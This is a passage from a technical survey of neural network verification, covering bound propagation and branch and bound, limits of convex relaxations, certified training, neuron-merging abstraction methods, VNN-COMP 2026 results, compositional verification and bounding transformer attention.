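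Stopping the search early also gives good bounds. On a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, CROWN or DeepPoly alone verified 15.8% of the test images, and PRIMA, which considers several neurons together, verified 59.8%. Beta-CROWN verified 72.7% and took 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 seconds for PRIMA. At most 73.2% could have been verified, because attacks had already shown that the network was not robust on the rest.

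A **cutting plane** is an extra inequality that every real behaviour satisfies but some of the impossible behaviours in the relaxation do not. In the small network, *h*₁ ≤ 1 + *x*₂ always holds. If the neuron is off, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 1 + *x*₂, which is true because *x*₂ is at least −1. If the neuron is on, it becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 + *x*₂, which is true because *x*₁ is at most 1. Similarly, *h*₂ ≤ 1 − *x*₂. Adding the two inequalities gives *y* ≤ 2, the exact maximum, with no splits.

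The inequality is stronger than the upper line because it uses *x*₂ separately, not only the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. In a large network, it is hard to find useful inequalities among the many possible ones. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes them from a general-purpose solver for mixed integer programs, which combine linear inequalities with yes-or-no choices. It then adds these inequalities to the fast bounds through further multipliers.

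The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all three techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it won that year's competition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that the verifier can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

### Choosing splits from spurious counterexamples

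Branch and bound resembles counterexample-guided refinement, since both add detail after a failed proof. But most rules for choosing a neuron to split estimate how much each split would improve the bound over the whole case, without using the counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that the verifier should find the input at which the bound fails and split the neuron most responsible for the failure there.

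In one example, two neurons affect the output equally. The input of neuron A ranges over [−2, 18] and that of neuron B over [−4, 4]. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split A, but if the bound fails at a point where A's input is 8 and B's is 0, splitting B removes twice as much error there. At that point, A's upper line is at 9, one above the true output of 8, and B's is at 2, two above the true output of 0.

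DRG-BaB finds the point where the bound is worst without extra computation. The bound is already a linear formula in the network's inputs, so this point is a corner of the input box, and the sign of each coefficient determines which one. The verifier runs the real network on that input. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier scores each unstable neuron by multiplying the size of its coefficient by the gap between its upper line and its true output, then splits the neuron with the highest score.

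On the small network, this rule leads to the three-case proof above. The first bound is *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2, which is largest at *x*₁ = 1. The coefficient of *x*₂ is zero, so the method sets *x*₂ to the lower end of its range, −1. The network outputs 2 at (1, −1), so the counterexample is spurious. The first neuron has an input of 0 and a gap of 1, and the second has an input of 2 and a gap of 0, so the verifier splits the first neuron. In the remaining case, the worst point is *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, where the second neuron has a gap of 1.

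The score counts only errors in upper lines. Alpha-CROWN can adjust the slope of a lower line, but *l* and *u* fix the upper line, so splitting is the main way to improve it. Li and colleagues compared this score with one that also counts errors in lower lines. On the CIFAR-10 Base network, ignoring the lower lines cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 among the properties that both versions solved.

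They built the method into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, a standard rule that also uses only information the verifier already has, and with FSB, which tries several promising splits before choosing one. The table gives the averages for each network.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 branches, 9.8 s | 8 branches, 7.1 s | 6 branches, 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 branches, 25.2 s | 52,884 branches, 30.9 s | 19,768 branches, 19.6 s |
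| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 branches, 40.7 s | 48,757 branches, 29.4 s | 34,936 branches, 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 branches, 8.5 s | 996 branches, 9.6 s | 651 branches, 8.4 s |

The drop from 1,699 branches to 8 comes from a few hard properties, since the median on that network was 1 branch for BaBSR and 0 for DRG-BaB. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the properties, but a few very hard ones made its average worse. FSB had the fewest branches on all four networks and the lowest average time on three. Using the counterexample to choose splits takes little compute and often helps, but these results do not show that it is better than trying out the splits.

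A further test supports the idea that the guidance should come from the abstraction. Replacing the coefficients of the bound with the real network's gradients raised the average on the Deep network from 8 branches to more than 300,000. A real gradient is zero wherever a neuron is off, even if that neuron's upper line is the source of the error.

### What convex relaxations cannot do

The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU in terms of its input *z*. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limits a family of verifiers. Zonotopes, DeepPoly, CROWN and several seemingly different methods can do no better than the best linear program built from triangles.

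To find out how much this matters, they solved that program exactly for many networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. For one MNIST network with ordinary training, they estimated the share of test images that the network could misclassify if each pixel changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact solver with a time limit placed the share between 20.4% and 48.7%. The fast method could only show that it was at most 75.9%, and the best possible triangle relaxation lowered this bound to 65.7%. Better algorithms within the family could therefore improve only a little on the fast method.

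Intervals have stricter limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that, for some set of only three points on a line, interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network fully robust. The paper also considers points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must keep the right label within a distance of ½ from each point. For nine or more such points, interval analysis cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust, although robust networks exist. A network's output has to rise and fall to alternate between labels, and interval analysis adds up the uncertainty from the rising and falling parts even where they cancel.

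*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) asks which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can handle every convex one, and relaxations that treat several neurons together can handle all of them. With two inputs, treating each neuron separately fails even for the maximum of two numbers. One network for this is

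max(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. The inequality *h* ≤ 1 − *x*₂, which has the same form as the cutting plane above, gives exactly 1.

Such inequalities get past the barrier because they don't reduce a neuron's inputs to the single number *z*. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used them to build a fast verifier that beat the best possible triangle relaxation. Researchers could therefore hope that a relaxation covering enough neurons at once would always be exact.

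In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that a verifier that describes each layer by a convex set cannot always find exact bounds, however many neurons it considers together. In their example, the first part of a network can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). A convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The second part of the network computes |*u*₁ − 1| + |*u*₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every point the first part can produce but 0 at (1, 1). The verifier therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

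Describing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers less than all, two parts of the network can be separated by adding layers that only copy their inputs, until the relaxation no longer covers both parts. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

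The result does not affect branch and bound, because splitting replaces one convex set with several. Mao and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, branch and bound needs no more subproblems with the best relaxation of whole layers than with one that treats neurons separately. In one example, it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. But computing the best relaxation is slow, so fewer subproblems do not guarantee a faster proof.

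### Training networks that are easier to verify

How loose a bound is depends on the network as well as the method. If the weights on *x*₂ in the small network were zero, both neurons would compute ReLU(*x*₁) and intervals would give the exact range of *y*, [0, 2], but the network would ignore *x*₂. Certified training makes a similar trade by adjusting the weights so that a chosen relaxation gives tight bounds.

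Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures the errors on the training examples. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each example and minimises the loss there, but the search may miss a worse change. Certified training uses the relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes, and minimises that. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the combination used in an early interval method:

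κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (bound on the worst loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and gradually lowers it to 0, while the size of the permitted changes grows to its final value.

Salman and colleagues measured how training affects these bounds on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. With adversarial training, the network misclassified 3.3% of unchanged test images. The best triangle relaxation could prove only that such changes would cause errors on at most 61.6% of the images, and an exact solver lowered this bound to 34.4% before running out of time. With certified training, the relaxation gave a bound of 17.2% and the exact solver arrived at 14.5%, while the error on unchanged images rose only to 4.1%. That error was much higher, at 39.2%, for networks trained for changes of up to 0.3.

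The best results currently come from training with intervals, the loosest of the relaxations. Kaulen and colleagues find this surprising, but a loose relaxation can work if training produces a network on which it is accurate enough. CROWN-IBP starts training with intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, then moves to intervals alone.

More recent methods don't compute a strict bound during training, which preserves more accuracy. SABR applies intervals to a small box around a harmful change instead of the full range of changes. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss from an attack. A low value of either loss does not prove the network robust over the full range, so researchers check the finished network with a complete verifier. They report its standard accuracy, measured on unchanged images, and its certified accuracy, the share of images that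 the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, while the best ordinary networks had a standard accuracy above 95%. Progress since then is hard to judge from single results, because each method has settings that trade one kind of accuracy for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched automatically for the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy that each method could reach. They found that many published results came from poorly chosen settings, and that recent advances were smaller than they appeared in the original papers, especially for larger changes to the input. SABR was generally best when standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

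## Replacing a neural network with a smaller one

Bound propagation methods such as CROWN keep every neuron of a network and simplify the calculation at each one. Another approach is to merge neurons into groups and verify the smaller network in place of the original. The work of a complete verifier can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so removing even a few could save a lot of time.

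Take a network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) + ReLU(3*x*).

The network *y* = ReLU(2*x*) + ReLU(3*x*), with *x* between 0 and 1, outputs 5*x*, which is at most 5. Replacing the first neuron with a copy of the second gives a one-neuron network, 2·ReLU(3*x*), which outputs 6*x*. Since 6*x* is never smaller than 5*x* and is at most 6, the merged network is enough to prove a requirement that *y* is at most 7. If the requirement is that *y* is at most 5.5, the proof fails because the merged network outputs 6 at *x* = 1. The true output there is 5, so this counterexample is spurious, and splitting the merged neuron into the original two removes it.

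### Neurons that raise or lower the output

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) turned this idea into a general method, CEGAR-NN. The method assumes that the network has a single output and that the requirement sets an upper limit on that output. Adding a few neurons brings many other requirements into this form. The smaller network is an over-approximation if its output is at least as high as the original's for every permitted input.

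Guaranteeing this requires knowing how each neuron affects the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value raises the output, and decreasing if raising its value lowers the output. Many neurons do both, because they feed several others. Suppose a neuron feeds an increasing neuron with weight 2 and a decreasing neuron with weight 4. The method makes two copies of it, each with all the original incoming weights. One copy keeps only the outgoing weight of 2 and is increasing, and the other keeps only the outgoing weight of 4 and is decreasing. The network still computes the same output. CEGAR-NN also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so one neuron can become four.

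The method can then merge any two neurons of the same kind in the same layer. For each incoming weight, it keeps the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are increasing and the smaller if they are decreasing. It adds the outgoing weights together. A merged increasing neuron therefore has a value at least as high as either original, and adding the outgoing weights has the same effect as raising both originals to that value, which can only raise the output. Lowering decreasing neurons also raises the output, so the merged network is sound by construction.

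The rule for incoming weights works only if the values they multiply are not negative. Hidden-layer values are never negative, because they come from a ReLU, but a network's inputs can be. At *x* = −1, the neurons ReLU(−2*x*) and ReLU(−3*x*) add up to 5. The larger weight is −2, so the merged network would output 2·ReLU(−2*x*), which is only 4. One remedy is to measure each input from its lowest possible value and adjust the biases to match.

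When a counterexample is spurious, CEGAR-NN separates an original neuron whose incoming weights and value both differ greatly from those of its merged neuron. In one example, three neurons have weights of 1, 4 and 2 on an input that equals 1 at the counterexample. Their other input is 0, so their values are also 1, 4 and 2. The merged neuron has a weight and a value of 4. Multiplying the difference in weight by the difference in value gives 9, 0 and 4, so the method separates the first neuron. A split never raises the output, and no merged neurons remain after finitely many splits, so the method is complete if the underlying verifier is.

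### Interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge neurons without sorting them first. In their interval neural networks, a weight can be any number in a given interval. When the two neurons in the example are merged, the new neuron's incoming weight is the interval [2, 3].

The outgoing weights are both 1, which gives the interval [1, 1]. The method multiplies this interval by the number of merged neurons because one neuron now replaces two. The output then lies between 4*x* and 6*x*, which includes the true output, 5*x*. Without the multiplication, the interval would be unsound, because at *x* = 1 the smaller network could output only values from 2 to 3, while the true output is 5.

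The proof of soundness uses averages. At *x* = 1 the original neurons have values 2 and 3. A merged neuron with the average value, 2.5, and an outgoing weight of 2 gives 5, the original sum. In general, some weight in the enlarged interval makes the average reproduce the original sum, so the interval network can produce every output of the original. It bounds the output from below as well as above, but the verifier has to support interval weights. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the interval network into a mixed integer program.

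The method was tested on ACAS Xu networks, with neurons merged at random. The solver did not finish on a full network. It finished on the merged networks, but its running time rose steeply with the number of neurons left. For the smallest merged networks, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons were merged together. The method has no refinement step to correct a poor grouping.

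### Neurons that behave alike on data

One way to choose groups is to cluster neurons that take similar values on the same inputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a set of inputs, such as images of digits, records the value of every neuron for each input, and groups the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm. From each cluster, it keeps the most central neuron with its own incoming weights, deletes the rest, and adds their outgoing weights to those of the neuron it keeps.

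The result is not an over-approximation. If the method keeps ReLU(2*x*) and deletes ReLU(3*x*), it produces 2·ReLU(2*x*), which is at most 4. Verifying only this network would lead to the false conclusion that *y* never exceeds 4.5. A sound proof has to add a bound on the error. The two neurons differ by *x*, which is at most 1, so *y* is at most 4 + 1 = 5.

That error bound has to cover every permitted input, but *DeepAbstract* calculates the distances between neurons from a set of data points. If the only data point were *x* = 0.2, the distance would be 0.2, and adding it to 4 would give 4.2, which is too low. Ashok and colleagues combine the distances from all their data points, which leaves some margin. A strict guarantee would still require a limit on how much the neurons can differ over the whole input range.

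The experiments suggest that wide networks contain many redundant neurons. The method removed 62% of the neurons from a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. With layers of 50 neurons, it could remove only 6%. DeepPoly ran out of time after an hour on the classifier with layers of 1,000, but finished in under 21 minutes on its reduced version. An engineer could also deploy the smaller network instead of the original, and a proof about the smaller network would then need no error bound.

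Transferring a proof from the smaller network to the original is harder. DeepPoly alone proved a classifier with six layers of 300 neurons robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. When the method first removed 15% of the neurons, the whole process took 36 minutes and proved the original network robust on 195 images. With 19% removed, DeepPoly still proved the smaller network robust on 196 images, but none of those proofs applied to the original because the error bounds were too loose.

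### Making networks smaller in practice

Elboher and colleagues combined CEGAR-NN with Marabou, a complete solver, and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The method first copies neurons, which raised the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200. On 90 queries about safety rules, with a limit of 20 hours each, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. Among queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds for the combination and 63,671 seconds for Marabou alone.

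The merged networks that settled these queries averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were easier to verify because many of the original neurons stayed merged. In a test on 900 robustness queries, CEGAR-NN solved 805, fewer than the 893 that Marabou solved on its own. On the 805 queries that CEGAR-NN solved, the networks shrank to an average of 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

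Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced the cost of preparing the network. Their tool, NARv, makes at most two copies of each neuron. It can also freeze a neuron, which means replacing it with a constant: an upper bound on its value if it is increasing, or a lower bound if it is decreasing. Freezing ReLU(2*x*) at 2 turns the example into

2 + ReLU(3*x*),

which is at most 5. This network has only one neuron, yet it proves the limit of 5.5 that merging could not. It is less accurate for small *x*, since at *x* = 0 it outputs 2 instead of 0. To refine the network, NARv splits merged neurons or restores frozen ones. It has to restrict the order of these steps, because undoing them in any order could produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation.

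On ACAS Xu robustness queries, NARv's final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, depending on how much the inputs could change. CEGAR-NN's averaged between 684 and 887. For the largest changes, NARv solved 886 of 900 queries within an hour each, while the better version of CEGAR-NN solved 327.

Liu and colleagues also tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, using 25 queries for each size of change and a limit of ten hours per query. The table gives the number of queries solved and the average time.

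| Largest change per pixel | Marabou alone | Marabou with NARv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25 solved, 60 s | 25 solved, 100 s |
| 0.03 | 22 solved, 7,085 s | 25 solved, 972 s |
| 0.04 | 15 solved, 17,063 s | 25 solved, 2,458 s |
| 0.05 | 7 solved, 28,465 s | 20 solved, 8,057 s |

NARv slowed Marabou down on the easiest queries but helped it greatly on the rest. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 600 hidden neurons, Planet, another complete solver, solved 1 of 48 queries without NARv and 21 with it.

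### Reducing the cost of refinement

After a spurious counterexample, CEGAR-NN splits a neuron and restarts verification from the beginning. Several rounds of this can take longer than verifying the original network directly. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a method that reuses some of the work from earlier rounds.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the merged network has no counterexample in which a certain merged neuron is on. It then finds a spurious counterexample with that neuron off, and splits the neuron into the original two. Any input that turned both of these on would also turn on the merged neuron, whose incoming sum is at least as large. The merged network's output would be at least as high too, so a counterexample with both neurons on would also be a counterexample for the merged network, which the verifier has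 already ruled out. It can therefore record that the two neurons are never both on in a counterexample. Whenever it later considers a case with one of them on, it sets the other to off.

This reasoning is sound, but it requires modifying the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN and NARv can use any unmodified, complete verifier that returns counterexamples.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to avoid refinement by changing the requirement along with the network. Their example is

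*y* = 3·ReLU(10*x*) + 4·ReLU(*x*),

with *x* between 20 and 21 and a limit of 800 on *y*. The true output lies between 680 and 714. The merged network, 7·ReLU(10*x*), outputs between 1,400 and 1,470, so it breaks the limit. But its output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's. It is therefore enough to prove that the merged output is at most 800 + 686 = 1,486, which is true.

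In this example, the upper bound of 714 proves the requirement without any merging. The same holds whenever the difference comes from one fixed bound on each network's output, as it does here. If the bound on the original network were above 800, the merged network would break the adjusted limit on every input.

Cohen and colleagues tested their tool on ACAS Xu and on three digit classifiers with 144 to 320 hidden neurons. It finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for CEGAR-NN, though CEGAR-NN finished more on one of the classifiers. Part of the improvement may come from the bounds that the tool computes on the original network, since CEGAR-NN does not compute them.

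### Why the leading tools use bound propagation

The first example suggests why merging has not displaced bound propagation. Interval bounds are 2 for ReLU(2*x*) and 3 for ReLU(3*x*), which gives a bound of 5 for *y*. Merging discards the difference between the two neurons' weights, and the verifier has to undo the merge to recover it. Bound propagation keeps all the weights. It also runs on a GPU, so having somewhat fewer neurons saves relatively little time.

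*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents ARVerifier, a tool that merges neurons with overlapping ranges, similar values on selected inputs and similar incoming weights. It gives priority to merging in later layers, because an error there passes through fewer remaining layers. It uses inputs from an adversarial attack to decide when to stop merging, since these lie close to the point where the original network would change its answer.

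On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, Marabou solved 20 of 25 queries and took 720 seconds on average. With ARVerifier, it solved all 25 and took 523 seconds. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 25 without merging and took 0.31 seconds. The GPU it ran on helped, but the choice of verifier clearly mattered far more here than the merging.

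ARVerifier can also use α,β-CROWN as its verifier. The digit classifiers in the table have 256 neurons per layer, and each query had a time limit of 30 minutes.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | α,β-CROWN alone | With ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | (safety rules) | 186 solved, 7.9 s | 186 solved, 9.5 s |
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.02 | 25 solved, 0.4 s | 25 solved, 2.2 s |
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.05 | 25 solved, 0.3 s | 25 solved, 3.3 s |
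| Digits, 4 layers | 0.02 | 25 solved, 1.3 s | 25 solved, 5.4 s |
| Digits, 4 layers | 0.05 | 19 solved, 497 s | 21 solved, 421 s |
| Digits, 6 layers | 0.02 | 24 solved, 77 s | 25 solved, 52 s |
| Digits, 6 layers | 0.05 | 12 solved, 941 s | 16 solved, 838 s |

Merging slowed the easy queries but sped up the hard ones. Overall, it raised the number solved from 316 to 323 and cut the total time by 12%. This is the best evidence that merging can help a leading tool, but each row for the digit classifiers covers only 25 images. α,β-CROWN also ran with its default settings, although Liu, Dong and colleagues note that it needs manual tuning for networks of different sizes.

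The networks also shrank very little. Of the six-layer classifier's 1,536 hidden neurons, about 1,480 remained after the initial merging. Much of the merging only made up for copies the method had created beforehand. With a third verifier, Verinet, ARVerifier still took 21% less total time than NARv and 47% less than CEGAR-NN, both earlier merging tools.

Most of this work concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues note that a convolutional network can be rewritten in that form, but that recurrent networks, which feed values back into themselves, remain an open problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explores another possible use of merging, which is to produce proofs that a separate program can check. For ordinary verification, Liu and colleagues suggest trying abstract interpretation first, so that merging does not slow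 down the easy queries.

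## How large a network can be verified

Most of the networks so far have had between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020, also tests verifiers on much larger ones.

### The 2026 competition

Each query in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. That allows about two minutes for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, and an average of 20 minutes for each of the 18 queries about the largest image classifier. Each team picks one of three rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and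 the other two have GPUs with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. The table shows seven of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Queries settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 |
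|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 4 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 6 | 4 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 9 | – |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came within 3% of its score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a mixed integer solver, and branch and bound on a GPU. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

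SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. Even without a GPU, it settled 46% of the queries. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the leading tools' advantage comes from the harder proofs.

Some results in the "proofs" column are not strict proofs. NNV's statistical method for larger networks and input sets gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

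The 2025 competition used the same machines and scoring, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but it had 16 benchmarks in the regular track and ranked seven tools, so its scores are not comparable with those of 2026. The largest image classifier moved from the extended track to the regular one, which is one sign of progress. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half the participants vote for it, so more teams now seem willing to attempt that network.

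The leading tool also improved when its developers added a procedure that discards the parts of a case in which the property already holds. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that this can reduce the number of cases by up to 96%.

The 94% figure describes the chosen benchmarks, not neural networks in general. Participants have little reason to vote for benchmarks that their tools cannot run, and the proposers choose the networks, the properties and the size of the permitted changes. However, the proposers of several benchmarks made them harder by removing the queries that plain CROWN could already prove.

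### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights and biases and classifies photographs described by 150,528 numbers. Some of its queries allow a single pixel to change, and others allow all of the numbers to change. If only one pixel can change, most neurons probably stay on or stay off for every permitted image, and the verifier can treat them as linear. The difficulty of verification depends far more on the number of unstable neurons, which are on for some permitted images and off for others, than on the number of weights.

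Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. A benchmark of much smaller networks, with between 100 and 35,000 parameters, encodes logic puzzles. These networks use the same kind of construction as the proof that verification is NP-complete, so even a small one can in principle be very hard to verify.

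A network can become harder to verify even when the function it computes stays the same. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites an existing network so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The size of the permitted change also has a large effect. In the previous section, Marabou's times on the digit classifier rose steeply as the permitted change grew. Benchmarks for larger networks often use very small changes. For example, MetaRoom, which tests object recognition for indoor robots on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

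Training also affects whether a network can be verified. Konstantin Kaulen used certified training to produce six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing in total.

| Images | Largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
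| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger change timed out least often, probably because that training restricts a network more. They were also much less accurate.

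The timeouts make it impossible to rank the first two networks by robustness. The wide network is robust on at least 60.28% of the images, and on up to 74.61% if it is also robust on all those that timed out. For the normal network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%.

### Memory, and splitting a network into parts

Verifying a large network can also take more memory than a GPU has. To bound 10,000 neurons in one layer in terms of 10,000 neurons in an earlier layer, CROWN may need a table of 100 million coefficients, even if the layers between them have few weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard implementations keep the weights and these coefficients on a single GPU. They adapted two techniques from large-model training to spread this data over several GPUs.

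Another solution is to verify the network in parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier cuts the network at some layer and chooses a condition *A* on the values there. It then proves two things:

- for every permitted input, the first part produces values that satisfy *A*;
- for all values that satisfy *A*, the second part produces an acceptable output.

Together these prove the property for the whole network, and the verifier never has to hold both parts in memory at once. The same argument works for any number of cuts.

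Choosing *A* well is hard because the first proof fails if *A* is too strong and the second fails if it is too weak. The small network in the section on bounds has two hidden neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and outputs their sum, which is at most 2. If the verifier cuts the network after the hidden neurons and *A* says only that each lies between 0 and 2, the first part satisfies *A*, and both ranges are exact. But the second proof must allow for *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 2, which never happens, so it gives only a bound of 4.

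*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, which finds such conditions by repeated refinement and passes each part of the network to an existing verifier. In a test with seven networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers. Slides by Duong and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use more memory as the number of residual blocks rises. These blocks are groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. CoVeNN's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest on deep networks that would cause other verifiers to run out of memory.

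### Why transformers are harder

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In an attention layer, it multiplies each token's numbers by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, it multiplies *i*'s query by *j*'s key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ into weights,

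*w*ⱼ = e^*s*ⱼ / (e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ),

which are positive and add up to 1. The output for token *i* is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. An attention layer usually has several heads, which do this side by side with different matrices.

**Products.** An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, and linear bounds handle this exactly. In attention, both factors are uncertain. If *q* and *k* each lie between −1 and 1, the graph of *qk* is a saddle, and two planes that lie on or above it are

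*qk* ≤ 1 + *q* − *k* and *qk* ≤ 1 − *q* + *k*.

At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At *q* = −1 and *k* = 1, the product is again −1, but the first plane is exact and the second gives 3. A standard earlier verifier always used the first plane.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between them. The lower of the two planes at each point is

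1 + *q* − *k* − ReLU(2*q* − 2*k*).

This is not linear, but a verifier can replace the ReLU with a lower line of slope α, as alpha-CROWN does for a neuron. The bound becomes 1 + (1 − 2α)(*q* − *k*), which equals the first plane if α = 0, the second if α = 1, and the constant 1 if α = ½. The verifier can then use gradient steps to adjust α for every product in the network.

The method was tested on ten classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, allowing changes to the embedding of one word. With one layer, it did about as well as the earlier verifier. With six layers, it could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could, because small improvements in each layer add up. On TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, the changes were up to about 2.7 times as large.

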